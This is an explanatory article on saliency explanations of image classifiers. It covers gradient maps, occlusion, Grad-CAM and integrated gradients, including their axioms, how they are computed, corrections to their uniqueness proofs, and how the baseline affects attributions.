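# Integrated gradients and class activation maps: what saliency explanations of image classifiers can and cannot show

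## How an image classifier scores a picture and what a saliency map adds

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and gives a score to each class on a fixed list, such as "dog", "cat" or "truck". A saliency map is a grid of numbers, usually shown as a heatmap, that indicates how much each part of the picture contributed to the classifier's output. The number for a single pixel or region is called its attribution. Saliency maps are post-hoc explanations, meaning that they are computed after training for a model that wasn't designed to produce explanations. The two best-known families are integrated gradients, which adds up the effect of each pixel as a blank image gradually turns into the real one, and class activation maps, which use location information from a late stage of the network. Grad-CAM is the most common type of class activation map. Researchers and engineers hope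 to use saliency maps to catch models that rely on the wrong thing, such as a hospital's marker on an X-ray or a pattern planted by an attacker.

Whether saliency maps are suitable for that use depends on what their values mean, which depends on how the classifier computes a score from pixels.

### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier receives a colour picture as a grid of numbers, with three per pixel for the strength of red, green and blue. Researchers developed most saliency methods for convolutional neural networks, which dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, before another design, the transformer, took over. *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), gives these dates and works through the sizes for a picture of 32 by 32 pixels.

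The basic component is a filter, a small block of weights, for example 5 by 5 pixels and three colours deep. At each position it covers 75 numbers of the picture. The network multiplies each number by the matching weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. The result is large where that part of the picture resembles the pattern in the weights. The filter then moves along by one pixel and the network repeats the calculation. In a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the filter fits at 28 positions in each direction, so the results form a 28 by 28 grid called a feature map. Six filters give six feature maps, which the next layer of filters takes as input in place of the three colours.

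A function called the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(x, 0), follows each layer. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Stacking layers would be pointless without such a function, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. With ReLU, a feature can be zero in one picture and positive in another. Many networks also shrink their feature maps by pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each small neighbourhood.

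Filters in early layers respond to edges and colours, and those in later layers respond to larger things. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) examined what activates the feature maps of a network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They found corners in the second layer, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole keyboards and dogs in the fifth. One map in the fifth layer responded to the grass in the background rather than to the objects. By the end of the convolutional part, a picture 224 pixels wide has become 256 maps of only 6 by 6 cells, so the late features hold a lot of information about what is in the picture but only a rough indication of where it is.

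The last layers turn these numbers into one raw number per class, called the class score or logit. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Suppose three classes score 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the second score falls from 1 to 0, the probability of the first class rises to 0.79 even though its own score has not changed, so an explanation of a class's probability is partly an explanation of the other classes' scores.

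### The gradient and the first saliency maps

The gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels lists, for each pixel value, the rate at which the score changes when that value changes slightly and all the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes how to adjust the weights during training, can compute the whole list in one backward pass through the network.

A toy classifier might take pictures of three pixels, with brightnesses a, b and c between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and score some class as 2a − b + 0c. The gradient of this score is (2, −1, 0). Brightening the first pixel by 0.1 raises the score by 0.2, brightening the second by 0.1 lowers it by 0.1, and brightening the third has no effect on it. Because the formula is linear, the gradient is the same for every picture.

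Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear score like this one, in which the size of a weight is a natural measure of a pixel's importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear formula approximates it well very close to any one image, and the weights in that formula are the gradient at that image. To make a map, they computed the gradient of the class score, dropped the signs, and gave each pixel the largest of its three colour values. They noted that Baehrens and colleagues had used a similar technique for Bayesian classification in 2010. In the toy classifier, dropping the signs leaves (2, 1, 0), which no longer shows that the second pixel counts against the class.

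"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" tested the expectation that pixels with large gradients lie on the object by using saliency maps to find objects. A colour-segmentation program took the 5 per cent of pixels with the largest gradients as a sample of the object and filled in the rest. With five guesses per image, the procedure missed the object in 46.4 per cent of the test images in a 2013 competition, compared with 29.9 per cent for the winner, which was trained on location labels. This is a respectable result for a method trained only on class labels. It shows that large gradients tend to lie on or near the object, but not whether the classifier's score came from there.

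### Multiplying by the pixel, or covering it up

A plain gradient doesn't measure how much of a feature the picture contains. Suppose the three pixels have brightnesses 0.2, 0.9 and 1.0, so the score is 0.4 − 0.9 + 0 = −0.5 (raw scores can be negative). Multiplying each gradient entry by its pixel's brightness gives 0.4, −0.9 and 0, which add up to the score. The plain gradient was largest for the first pixel, but the second pixel's contribution to this score is the largest in magnitude. The third pixel is the brightest but still gets 0, because the score doesn't depend on it.

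Occlusion measures attributions more directly, by covering part of the image, running the classifier again and recording how far the score falls. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and plotted the probability of the correct class for each position. On a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the top answer became "tennis ball". A feature can also be strongly active but matter little to the output. In a photograph of a car, the lettering on the car produced the strongest feature map in the fifth layer, but covering the wheel lowered the probability of the correct class most.

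For the toy classifier, occlusion with black gives exactly the same numbers as gradient times pixel. With mid-grey, of brightness 0.5, it does not.

| Pixel | Brightness | Gradient | Gradient × brightness | Fall in score, covered with black | Fall in score, covered with grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| b | 0.9 | −1 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| c | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

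The first pixel's attribution changes sign because grey is brighter than the pixel's original value. Removing part of a picture always means putting something else in its place, so the attribution depends on the replacement.

The agreement in the black column follows from a general result. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved that occlusion with zeros, gradient times input and integrated gradients from a zero image all give the same attributions on a linear model. On other models they can differ. Suppose the score is the larger of two pixels, max(a, b), and both pixels are white. Covering either one leaves the score at 1, so occluding one pixel at a time gives both an attribution of zero, even though covering both together lowers the score to 0. Patch size also matters in real networks.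 In one photograph that Ancona and colleagues tested, the occlusion map centred on the main subject only when the grey patches were large. Occlusion is also slow because every patch needs its own run of the classifier, and they reported that some versions can take hours for a single image.

### Three questions for one heatmap

A reader may take a red patch on a heatmap to show which pixels the output is sensitive to, which pixels contributed to it, or why the model gave that output.

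A plain gradient measures only how sensitive the classifier's score is to changes in each pixel. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate the difference between sensitivity and evidence with a photograph of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers. Changing the flower pixels in the right way would uncover more of the rooster and probably raise the score, so a gradient map marks the flowers even though they are not evidence for a rooster. According to *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, a tutorial from the same year, the gradient of a car detector addresses the question "what makes this image more/less a car?" rather than "what makes this image a car?"

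Ancona and colleagues illustrate the same distinction with a formula that predicts total capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar should compare the rates, which favor the second investment by a factor of nearly ten. But if the first investment was $100,000 and the second $1,000, $105,000 of the final $115,000 came from the first. Both comparisons are correct. Sensitivity is the right measure for someone who wants to change the output, such as an attacker looking for the smallest alteration to a picture that will make the classifier fail, while contribution is better for explaining the output as it stands.

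Papers differ in how they use the word "saliency". *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), a paper on language models, uses it only for contribution and calls what gradients measure "sensitivity", while much of the work on images uses "saliency map" for both.

Even a perfect account of each pixel's contribution would not fully explain an output. For example, the score for two pixels could be their maximum, max(a, b), or their average, (a + b)/2. When both pixels are white, both formulas give 1, and a method that divides the score evenly between the pixels assigns one half to each. The two maps are identical, even though one white pixel is enough for a score of 1 under the first formula and both must be white under the second. Ancona and colleagues explain that one number per feature cannot fully express how features interact. A saliency map also leaves unclear what mattered within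 a highlighted area. A red patch on a dog's face doesn't show whether the score depended on the eyes, the fur or the outline.

### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities of explanations that people often confuse. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the process by which the model reached its output, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. The paper is about language models, but the terms apply equally to image classifiers, where a saliency map is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model relied on. A gradient map of the rooster accurately shows how sensitive the score is to each pixel, but it is misleading when read as a map of the evidence.

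An explanation can be faithful to the model without being convincing to people, and the reverse is also possible. Fleuret's lecture slides, *Deep learning*, include an occlusion map for a photograph of a penguin that marks the ice, but not the penguin, as very important to the classifier. The map looks wrong to most people. If it is faithful, though, it is the most useful map in the set, because it reveals that the classifier relies on the background. Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about explanations that are convincing but false. They imagine a judge who receives such an explanation along with a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and they call this possibly the worst case of all.

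Asking people whether a map looks right can therefore measure only plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. They also reject comparison with human-made answers, because those record what the model *should* have used. Better performance by users does not show that an explanation reflects how the model works either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system for text that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

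They also think it is futile to ask for perfect faithfulness. An explanation simplifies, so it will always be unfaithful on some input, and a single counterexample proves little about how useful it is in practice. They would rather know how faithful a method is, for which models and on which kinds of input. That seems the right standard for saliency maps too, though it requires more of users, who have to know whether the method is faithful enough in their case.

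Much current practice still relies on whether a map looks plausible. These maps are used heavily in medical imaging. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* (2026) covers 127 studies of classifiers, of which 47 used some explanation method and 31 used Grad-CAM, typically to illustrate where the model focused. *Interpretable Prostate Cancer Detection using a Small Cohort of MRI Images* (2026) presents Grad-CAM maps for the eight cancer scans with the highest predicted probability. The maps mostly highlight the central prostate and pelvic region, which the paper takes as support for the hypothesis that the model has learned clinically relevant features rather than artefacts. The maps look as a doctor would hope, but this counts in the model's favour only if there is separate reason to think that Grad-CAM tracks what this model used.

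Larger comparisons are less encouraging. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) compared the hottest point of Grad-CAM maps with radiologists' outlines of 520 findings on chest X-rays. For a convolutional network, the point fell inside the outline in 57.5 per cent of cases, compared with 88.8 per cent when radiologists marked a single point themselves. A miss can mean that the network relied on something outside the outline, or that it relied on the right region but the map highlighted the wrong one. The outlines can't be used to tell which happened, because they show where the disease is, not what the network used.

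## Integrated gradients: definition, axioms and computation

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to fix a flaw in saliency maps that use the gradient at a single image.

They illustrate the flaw with a network that has one input, x, and the output f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2, the gradient is therefore 0, and so is gradient times input. Both measures would assign no importance to the network's only input, even though changing x from 2 to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

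An image classifier's output can flatten out in the same way. Once a photograph contains plenty of evidence for a dog, a little more or less evidence may hardly change the score, and the softmax probability can't go above 1. The gradient can then be tiny for the pixels that made the classifier confident. Sundararajan and colleagues say this is why gradient maps sometimes highlight irrelevant parts of a picture.

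Integrated gradients averages the slope from x = 0 to x = 2. The slope is 1 over the first half of that distance and 0 over the second half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance, 2, gives 1, which equals the rise in the output.

### The formula

Let x be the picture, x′ the baseline (a reference image, often all black) and F the classifier's output for one class. The attribution of the i-th pixel value is

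IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

The expression x′ + α(x − x′) is a blend of the two images, running from the baseline at α = 0 to the picture at α = 1. With a black baseline, α = 0.3 gives the picture at 30 per cent of its brightness. ∂F/∂xᵢ is the gradient entry for this pixel value at that blend. Because α runs from 0 to 1, the integral is the average of that entry over all the blends. Multiplying this average rate by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the change in the pixel value from baseline to picture, gives the amount of change in F attributed to that pixel value.

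A positive attribution means the pixel raised the output along the path from the baseline to the picture, and a negative one means the pixel lowered it. To draw the map, programs usually add up the attributions of each pixel's three colour values. F can be the class score or the softmax probability; Sundararajan and colleagues used outputs between 0 and 1.

A linear model has the same gradient at every blend of the baseline and the image, so integrated gradients from a black baseline agrees with gradient times input. The two methods can differ only when the gradient changes along the path from the baseline to the image.

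### Why the attributions add up

The attributions from integrated gradients add up to the model's output for the image minus its output for the baseline. This property, called completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus.

1. Write g(α) for the output at blend α, so that g(0) = F(x′) and g(1) = F(x). The fundamental theorem gives F(x) − F(x′) = ∫₀¹ g′(α) dα: the total change is the sum of all the small changes along the way.
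2. All the pixel values move at once, each at its own constant speed xᵢ − x′ᵢ. By the chain rule, g′(α) is the sum over all pixel values of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ, with the gradient taken at blend α.
3. Integrating this sum term by term gives one integral per pixel value, and each of them is IGᵢ(x). So F(x) − F(x′) = IG₁(x) + IG₂(x) + … + IGₙ(x).

Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the output at the baseline is close to zero. The attributions then add up to roughly the whole output, which makes them easier to interpret.

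The original proof had a gap because it assumed only that F is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021) pointed out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that this isn't enough. For example, Cantor's staircase is a continuous curve that climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is 0 almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas repaired the proof by adding two conditions. The output must not change faster than some fixed rate, which holds for common networks, and the gradient must exist at almost every point of the path from baseline to picture.

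The gradient condition can fail even in a simple case. Suppose the score is max(a, b) and both pixels go from black to white together. Then a equals b along the whole path, where the maximum has a kink and therefore no gradient, so integrated gradients is undefined. A program will still return an answer, because software normally treats the slope of ReLU at 0 as 0. That answer depends on how the network computes the maximum. If it uses ReLU(a − b) + b, all the credit goes to b, and if it uses ReLU(b − a) + a, all the credit goes to a. A tie is unlikely to last for the whole path in a large trained network, but the example shows that theorems about the exact integral may not hold for a program's output.

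### Sensitivity and implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues justified integrated gradients mainly with axioms, properties that they thought any attribution method should have. They began with the axioms and looked for a method that satisfied them, because every test they could think of mixed up errors from unnatural test pictures, a badly behaved model and a bad attribution method.

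One of these, sensitivity, requires that if the picture and the baseline differ in a single value and their outputs differ too, that value gets a non-zero attribution. Plain gradients break this axiom, as the one-input network shows. Integrated gradients satisfies it because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is 0 for every value that equals its baseline, so the one value that differs must account for the whole change in output.

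Two existing methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, avoided the problem differently. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation at the picture with its activation at the baseline. It replaces the slope with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. Because this ratio is taken over a large step, a flat stretch at the picture does not by itself make it zero. DeepLIFT also gives 1 in the one-input network. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backward from the output, dividing it among the units of each layer and keeping the total the same from layer to layer.

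Both methods break the other axiom, implementation invariance. Under this axiom, two networks that produce the same output for every possible input must get the same attributions, however differently they compute it. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed a pair of such networks:

- Network A computes ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)).
- Network B computes ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

The networks differ only in whether they subtract 1 before or after a ReLU. When x₁ is at least 1, this makes no difference, and when x₁ is below 1, both outputs are 0. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both networks output 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions for the two inputs are:

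| Method | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |

In network A, the outer ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises only from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT halves the contributions of 3 and −1 from the two inputs. In network B, the outer ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT leaves the contributions of 2 and −1 unchanged. Integrated gradients uses only the gradient of the network's overall function, which doesn't depend on where the subtraction happens. Along the straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), both networks output 0 until halfway, and then the gradient is (1, −1). The attributions are therefore 1.5 and −0.5, half of 3 and half of −1.

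The argument for implementation invariance is that training can produce either of two networks that compute the same function by chance, and a user would not want the explanation to depend on which one it produced.

Three more axioms complete the usual set:

- **Linearity:** if a model's output is a weighted sum of the outputs of two models, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. Integrated gradients satisfies this because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients.
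- **Dummy:** an input that never affects the output gets zero. Its gradient is zero everywhere, so the average is too.
- **Symmetry preservation:** suppose that swapping two inputs never changes the output, and that the two have equal values in the picture and equal values in the baseline. Then they get equal attributions. On a straight line from baseline to picture, two such inputs stay equal all the way, and so do their gradient entries.

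### The minimum of two inputs

These axioms still leave room for disagreement about how to divide credit among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₂ is three times x₁, so x₁ is always the minimum and the gradient is (1, 0). Integrated gradients therefore attributes 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂.

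The Shapley-Shubik method, which comes from economics, switches the inputs one at a time from their baseline values to their real ones and averages the change in output from each switch over all possible orders. Switching x₁ first leaves the output at min(1, 0) = 0, and switching x₂ then raises it to 1, so x₂ gets all the credit. In the opposite order x₁ gets all the credit, so the average is one half each. Occlusion, which covers one input at a time, instead gives each input a credit of 1, because setting either to 0 lowers the output by 1.

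Suppose a pile has one left glove and three right gloves, which make one pair. The left glove is the answer if the question is which kind limited the number of pairs as the pile grew in proportion, but both kinds are equally necessary if the question is what each contributes compared with having none of it. Neither method is wrong. Both satisfy completeness, implementation invariance, linearity, dummy and symmetry preservation, so these axioms can't decide between them, and Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

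Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give an example that favours integrated gradients. They take the function x¹⁰⁰y at x = y = 2, with a baseline of 0 for both variables, so the output is 2¹⁰¹. Shapley-Shubik divides this output equally, while integrated gradients gives 100/101 of it to x and 1/101 to y, in proportion to how often each appears in the multiplication. They consider the equal split naive, but there is a reason for it, since setting either variable to 0 makes the whole product 0. Calling an input's share correct therefore makes little sense without saying which rule divides the credit.

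Integrated gradients is also more practical for images because it takes far less computation. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs even if each pixel counts as one, and those inputs can be ordered in 10,000! (factorial) ways. Following a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network, whereas integrated gradients takes at most a few hundred for the whole map.

### Computing it

No one can solve the integral exactly for a large network, so programs replace it with a sum over a limited number of blends. The procedure is short:

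1. Choose a baseline x′ and a number of steps m.
2. Make m blends of baseline and picture, x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) for k = 1, 2, …, m.
3. Run the classifier on each blend and compute the gradient of the class output by backpropagation.
4. Average the m gradients separately for each pixel value.
5. Multiply each average by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
6. Add up all the attributions and compare the total with F(x) − F(x′). If the two are too far apart, increase m and start again.

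Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5 per cent. For a highly non-linear translation network, they used 100 to 1,000 steps.

For the one-input network at x = 2 with a baseline of 0, the exact attribution is 1. The sum falls short because each step uses the slope at its end point, and the step that ends at the kink counts as flat.

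| Steps | Estimated attribution | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 40 | 0.95 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.98 | 2% |
| 300 | 0.993 | 0.7% |

Doubling the number of steps halves the error. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*, a 2026 paper on genetic data, gives a bound on the error for smooth models. The bound shrinks at the same rate and is larger when the gradient changes faster along the path. The placement of the blends also affects the error. Taking the slope at the middle of each step instead of the end gives exactly 1 in this example with 10 steps. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) describes an algorithm that spaces the blends to minimise an estimate of the error.

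Some models need many more steps than the original advice suggests. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) reports testing nine settings between 100 and 1,500 steps on language models. Results for three model families stabilized at around 500 steps, while those for a fourth, Qwen, were more erratic, and the main experiments used 1,000 steps for it. The number of steps needed can also vary with the baseline for the same model. In *XU-RS* (2026), another language model study, the final calculation used 512 points for 123 of the baselines and 2,048 for the other five.

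The comparison in step 6 is a good test of the arithmetic, but it can miss errors in individual attributions that cancel in the sum. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap between the two totals is exactly the numerical error of the summed integral. Suppose the score is ReLU(a − 0.5) − ReLU(b − 0.5), and pixels a and b both go from black to white. The exact attributions are 0.5 and −0.5. With five steps, the program returns 0.6 and −0.6. Each is 20 per cent too large in magnitude, yet they add up to 0, the correct total.

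*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) applies the same kind of integral to routes through a network instead of pixels, using 1,012 images of one class. The total was within 1 per cent of the change in output even at the lowest number of steps tested. The paper therefore also compares the individual contributions with their values at 512 steps. By 64 steps, their errors were at least 100 times smaller than a typical contribution. Users of integrated gradients can run a similar check by doubling the number of steps and seeing whether the map changes.

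### From cost sharing to a claim of uniqueness

The formula for integrated gradients is much older than deep learning. Economists have long studied how to divide the cost of a shared project among participants with different demands. One method, from Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley's 1974 book *Values of Non-Atomic Games*, is to increase all the demands proportionally from zero and charge each participant the average marginal cost of their demand along the way. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, write out this charge for a differentiable cost function. It is exactly the integrated gradients formula, with pixels in place of participants and the classifier's output in place of the cost.

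Sundararajan and colleagues used this connection to argue for integrated gradients over other reasonable methods. Path methods integrate the gradient along a route, straight or not, from baseline to picture. Citing a theorem on cost sharing that Eric Friedman published in 2004, Sundararajan and colleagues stated that only path methods always satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. They also offered a proof that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. They allowed one exception, since methods that average over several paths, such as Shapley-Shubik, can also satisfy all the axioms.

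Neither statement is true as worded. Lerma and Lucas found the problem with symmetry. The axiom applies only to two inputs that have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the picture. The path must keep such a pair equal. For example, with the score x₁ × x₂ and a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the attribution of x₁ is the area below the path and that of x₂ is the area above it, so a path that bulges to one side gives them unequal attributions. But if two pixels have different brightnesses in the photograph, the axiom doesn't restrict how their values change along the path. Lerma and Lucas constructed a path that is straight where the axiom applies and curved elsewhere, and it also preserves symmetry.

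They call their own example artificial and see no reason to give up the straight line because of it. However, some practical methods use other paths. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) proves that its path, which adapts to the model to reduce noise, also preserves symmetry.

The error about path methods was more fundamental. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) showed in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that Friedman's theorem doesn't carry over to deep networks, because its assumptions come from cost sharing. There, higher demand never lowers the cost, zero demand costs nothing, and no one pays a negative share. In contrast, a classifier's score can fall when a pixel gets brighter, and attributions can be negative.

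A path that doubles back can give a pixel a negative attribution even when brightening that pixel can never lower the score. For example, suppose the score is a × b for two pixels, a and b, with black as 0 and white as 1. The path starts with both pixels black, whitens a, whitens b, blackens a, blackens b, then whitens a and b again in that order. Pixel b raises the score by 1 each time it turns white and has no effect when it turns black, so it gets 2. Pixel a lowers the score by 1 when it turns black and has no effect at its other moves, so it gets −1. The attributions add up to 1, the total change in score, and the method also satisfies implementation invariance, linearity and dummy. This negative attribution could not occur on a path that moves each pixel in only one direction, or in an average of such paths.

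Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the theorem by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no attribution be negative if moving pixels from their baseline values towards their values in the picture never lowers the output. The only methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and dummy are averages of one-directional path methods. This result is weaker than the original claim appeared to be, because those averages include Shapley-Shubik as well as integrated gradients. They conjectured that the original axioms alone allow only averages of path methods, including methods whose paths are not one-directional.

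The same mistake had spread to other papers, including *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019), which made one of the claims that Lundstrom and colleagues corrected. That paper mainly criticized uniqueness claims for a rival method, Shapley values. It argued that researchers justified Shapley values by a uniqueness theorem but applied them in so many ways, with such different results, that the theorem had lost its meaning.

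Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later proved several correct versions. Each picks out integrated gradients, but from a different set of conditions.

| Methods under comparison | Conditions that leave only integrated gradients |
|---|---|
| Methods that use a single one-directional path | Symmetry preservation and affine scale invariance |
| All methods that use a baseline | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and proportionality |
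| All methods that use a baseline | Completeness, linearity, dummy and symmetric monotonicity, plus non-decreasing positivity for ReLU networks |
| All methods that use a baseline, on smooth (analytic) models | A fixed rule for dividing products of powers, and continuity when polynomials approximate the model |

Affine scale invariance means that an input's attribution doesn't change when its units do, for example when temperature is converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit or brightness is rescaled from 0–1 to 0–255. Symmetric monotonicity means that if one input always has at least as steep an effect as another, it must get at least as much attribution per unit of change, even when the two belong to different models.

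Proportionality applies to models whose output depends only on the sum of the inputs. With a zero baseline, each input's share of the output must be proportional to its size. If the output is the cube of x₁ + x₂ and the inputs are 1 and 3, the total is 64. Integrated gradients divides it into 16 and 48, while Shapley-Shubik gives 19 and 45. The proportional split seems right for two people who put money into the same fund. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality is less obviously suited to machine learning, and they think a single best attribution method is unlikely to exist.

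### What the axioms guarantee

The axioms hold for every model and picture that meet their conditions, which no experiment could establish. If an accurately computed attribution is non-zero, Dummy guarantees that the output depends on that input for at least some input values. Completeness means that attributions are measured in the same units as the output. If the attributions in a region add up to 0.2, that region accounts for 0.2 of the change in output along the chosen path. Sundararajan and colleagues used completeness to interpret a network that predicts whether a molecule will be active against a given target. For one molecule, pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46 per cent of the prediction score and all other pairs for −3 per cent.

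An attribution of zero is much less informative. In the minimum example, x₂ gets 0 even though setting it to 0 would reduce the output to 0. Sensitivity doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when the picture and the baseline differ in a single value, and a photograph differs from a black image almost everywhere. Symmetry preservation rarely applies to photographs either, since swapping two pixels usually changes a classifier's score at least slightly. Completeness fixes only the total, so a method that gave the entire change in output to the top left pixel of every picture would satisfy it.

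Implementation invariance limits how faithful a map can be, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, even when the method works as intended. The map depends only on the relation between the model's inputs and outputs, so two networks that compute the same function by different internal steps get identical maps. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know which pixels the output depends on, but it does not help someone who wants to know how the network combined them. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs or the logic the network uses.

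Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, object that the axioms are too restrictive. They prove that for a smooth model, any method with completeness, linearity and a version of dummy gives gradient times input (measured from the baseline) plus a remainder. If the method also responds smoothly to changes in the model, the remainder has an upper limit that grows with the model's curvature and the number of inputs. They suggest that known weaknesses of gradient times input, such as tracing the edges in a picture, may therefore carry over to every method of this kind. This is a concern for models that are close to linear. For a strongly curved network the limit allows very different maps, since a colour picture 224 pixels wide and high has 150,528 inputs. The two methods already differ in the one-input network used to motivate integrated gradients, where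 gradient times input gives 0 and integrated gradients gives 1.

The axiomatic approach rules out artefacts that would violate the axioms, but artefacts can still arise from the choice of baseline or path. Sundararajan and colleagues' conclusion that the approach rules out artefacts of the attribution method is therefore too strong. Sarpong and Commey argue that when two methods disagree, asking which one is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. They recommend that researchers report the assumptions behind a map along with the map.

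In the first applications of integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues compared its maps of photographs by eye with those from gradient times input, and judged that integrated gradients better reflected each photograph's distinctive features. For a network that grades eye disease from retinal images, the attributions were positive around the edges of lesions and negative inside them, so they inferred that the network relies on the boundary. Both results are plausible, but the researchers did not separately check what the networks used.

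In one chemistry model, integrated gradients gave identical attributions to several atoms in the same molecule although they were bonded to different atoms, which made no chemical sense. Sundararajan and colleagues examined the network's design and found that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. All atoms of the same type with the same numbers and types of bonds therefore contributed identically.

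## How the baseline and the path change integrated gradients

Integrated gradients satisfies its axioms with any baseline, so the axioms don't determine which one to use. But two baselines can give very different maps for the same image and network.

Because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, a black pixel always gets zero attribution with a black baseline, even where the object is black. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, show this with a photograph of a killer whale. The network classified it correctly and with high confidence, but the map left out the black parts of the whale. A baseline of any other single colour has the same effect on pixels of that colour.

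The baseline represents the absence of features, so a feature that matches it gets no credit. But a black pixel or a measurement of zero can also be meaningful. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is zero and the baseline is also zero, integrated gradients assigns blood sugar no importance, although that level would be fatal.

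### Three baselines for one product

Suppose the score is F = x₁ × x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the values of two pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white. Both pixels are white, so the score is 1. The gradient entry for x₁ is x₂, and the entry for x₂ is x₁.

With the baseline (0, 0), both pixels have the value α at blend α. Each gradient entry rises from 0 to 1 along the path and averages 1/2, so each pixel gets an attribution of 1/2. With the baseline (1, 0), the first pixel's value doesn't change, so its attribution is 0. The second pixel's value rises from 0 to 1 while its gradient entry stays at 1, so its attribution is 1. With the baseline (0, 1), the first pixel gets 1 and the second gets 0.

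| Baseline | Score at the baseline | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each row is correct for its own baseline. If the first pixel starts white, turning the second one white accounts for the whole rise in the score. If both start black, they share the rise. All three baselines score exactly 0, so the usual advice to choose one with an output close to zero doesn't help in choosing between them.

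The dependence on the baseline can be useful when the user has a particular comparison in mind. Sarpong and Commey mention baselines from another class, which suit users asking why the classifier chose one class over the other. But most users of saliency maps have no such comparison in mind and want a baseline that contains nothing.

### Blurred, random and averaged baselines

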